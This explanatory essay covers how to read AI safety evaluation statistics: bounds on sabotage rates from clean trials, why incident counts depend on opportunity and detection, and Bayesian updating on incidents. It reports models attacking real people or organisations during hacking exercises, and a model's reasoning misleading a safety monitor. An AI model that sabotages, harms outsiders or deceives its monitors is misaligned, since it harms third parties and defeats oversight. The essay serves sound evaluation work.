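UK AISI found no spontaneous sabotage in 297 scenarios. If those were independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by 297, or 1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. At that rate, a million such tasks would contain about 10,000 acts of sabotage. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the institute would need 300,000 trials with no sabotage.

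Trials are rarely independent, which makes the limit weaker. Opus 5.5's clean record came from 100 scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues ran three times each. Counting all 300 runs gives a limit of 1%, but if a model nearly always does the same thing when a scenario is repeated, the effective number of trials is closer to 100 and the limit is about 3%. Either limit applies only to situations like those in the test, so it doesn't cover kinds of pressure the test left out.

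### Two very different rates

Anthropic searched 481 million records and found seven runs with serious incidents, or about one per 69 million records. It also reports that Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 runs (21%) in the UK exercise. With so few runs, the true rate in that exercise could plausibly be from 11% to 35%.

The two figures answer different questions. Almost all of the 481 million records come from runs in which the model had no access to outsiders, no reason to attack them, or neither. The UK runs combined a hard hacking task with an open internet connection and disabled safeguards. The number of incidents that a search finds is roughly

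$$\text{found} = N \times o \times r \times d$$

where $N$ is the number of records, $o$ is the share with both opportunity and pressure, $r$ is the chance that the model then does harm, and $d$ is the chance that the search notices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of the records had both opportunity and pressure, that the model did harm in 20% of those, and that the search caught half of the cases. It would find seven. It would also find seven if there were 70,000 such records and a rate of 0.02%. The count alone can't tell these apart, although the second model is a thousand times safer.

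The rate depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of hacking exercises in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. The three incidents it disclosed in July involved six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, which is almost 3,000 times higher than one in 69 million. Many of the 141,000 runs probably had an honest solution, so the rate among runs without one could be even higher.

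The detection rate $d$ is just as uncertain. The first search missed a group of records with internet access, which included the fourth incident. In the second search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access, but Mythos 5's reasoning had already misled one of Anthropic's monitors and could have misled this review too. Anthropic could estimate $d$ by hiding known bad records among the others and counting how many the search finds.

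We can't estimate the number of accidents from either rate alone. We would have to multiply the conditional rate by the number of real tasks that offer both pressure and opportunity. The number of accidents can be large even when the overall rate is tiny. To use invented figures again, if agents did a billion tasks a year and one in a million was like the UK exercise, a 21% rate would mean 210 attacks.

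### How far one incident should move anyone

Suppose two people disagree about whether the pursuit of hard goals will keep producing harmful shortcuts in future models, even after developers clean up their scores. All the numbers in this example are invented. An optimist gives that claim a probability of 10%, and a pessimist gives it 70%. Then an incident like the Hugging Face attack happens. Both think that such an incident had an 80% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio, which is the first chance divided by the second, is 4. By Bayes' rule,

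$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The optimist's odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or from 10% to about 31%. The pessimist's rise from 7:3 to 28:3, or from 70% to about 90%. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, but their estimates are still about 60 percentage points apart.

In practice they would probably disagree about the ratio as well. The optimist might say that OpenAI's faulty scores made an attack 70% likely even if the claim is false. The ratio is then only about 1.14, and the optimist moves from 10% to 11%. This small update follows from a different explanation of the incident, not necessarily from stubbornness. More incidents of the same kind won't change that explanation, because it covers them too.

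The pessimist can make the opposite mistake by treating every incident as independent evidence. If most of the nineteen incidents OpenAI disclosed came from the same few faults in training, the later ones add little to the first. Multiplying by 4 for each one, which gives a factor of about 275 billion, would then make the pessimist far too certain.

Agreeing on the likelihoods before a test would prevent some of this. Suppose both people accept that, in the clean-score training experiment, the model is twenty times more likely to stay cooperative on hard new tasks if the claim is false than if it is true. If the model did stay cooperative, the pessimist would drop from 90% to about 32%, and the optimist from 31% to about 2%. A second, independent result of the same strength would bring the pessimist to about 2% as well.
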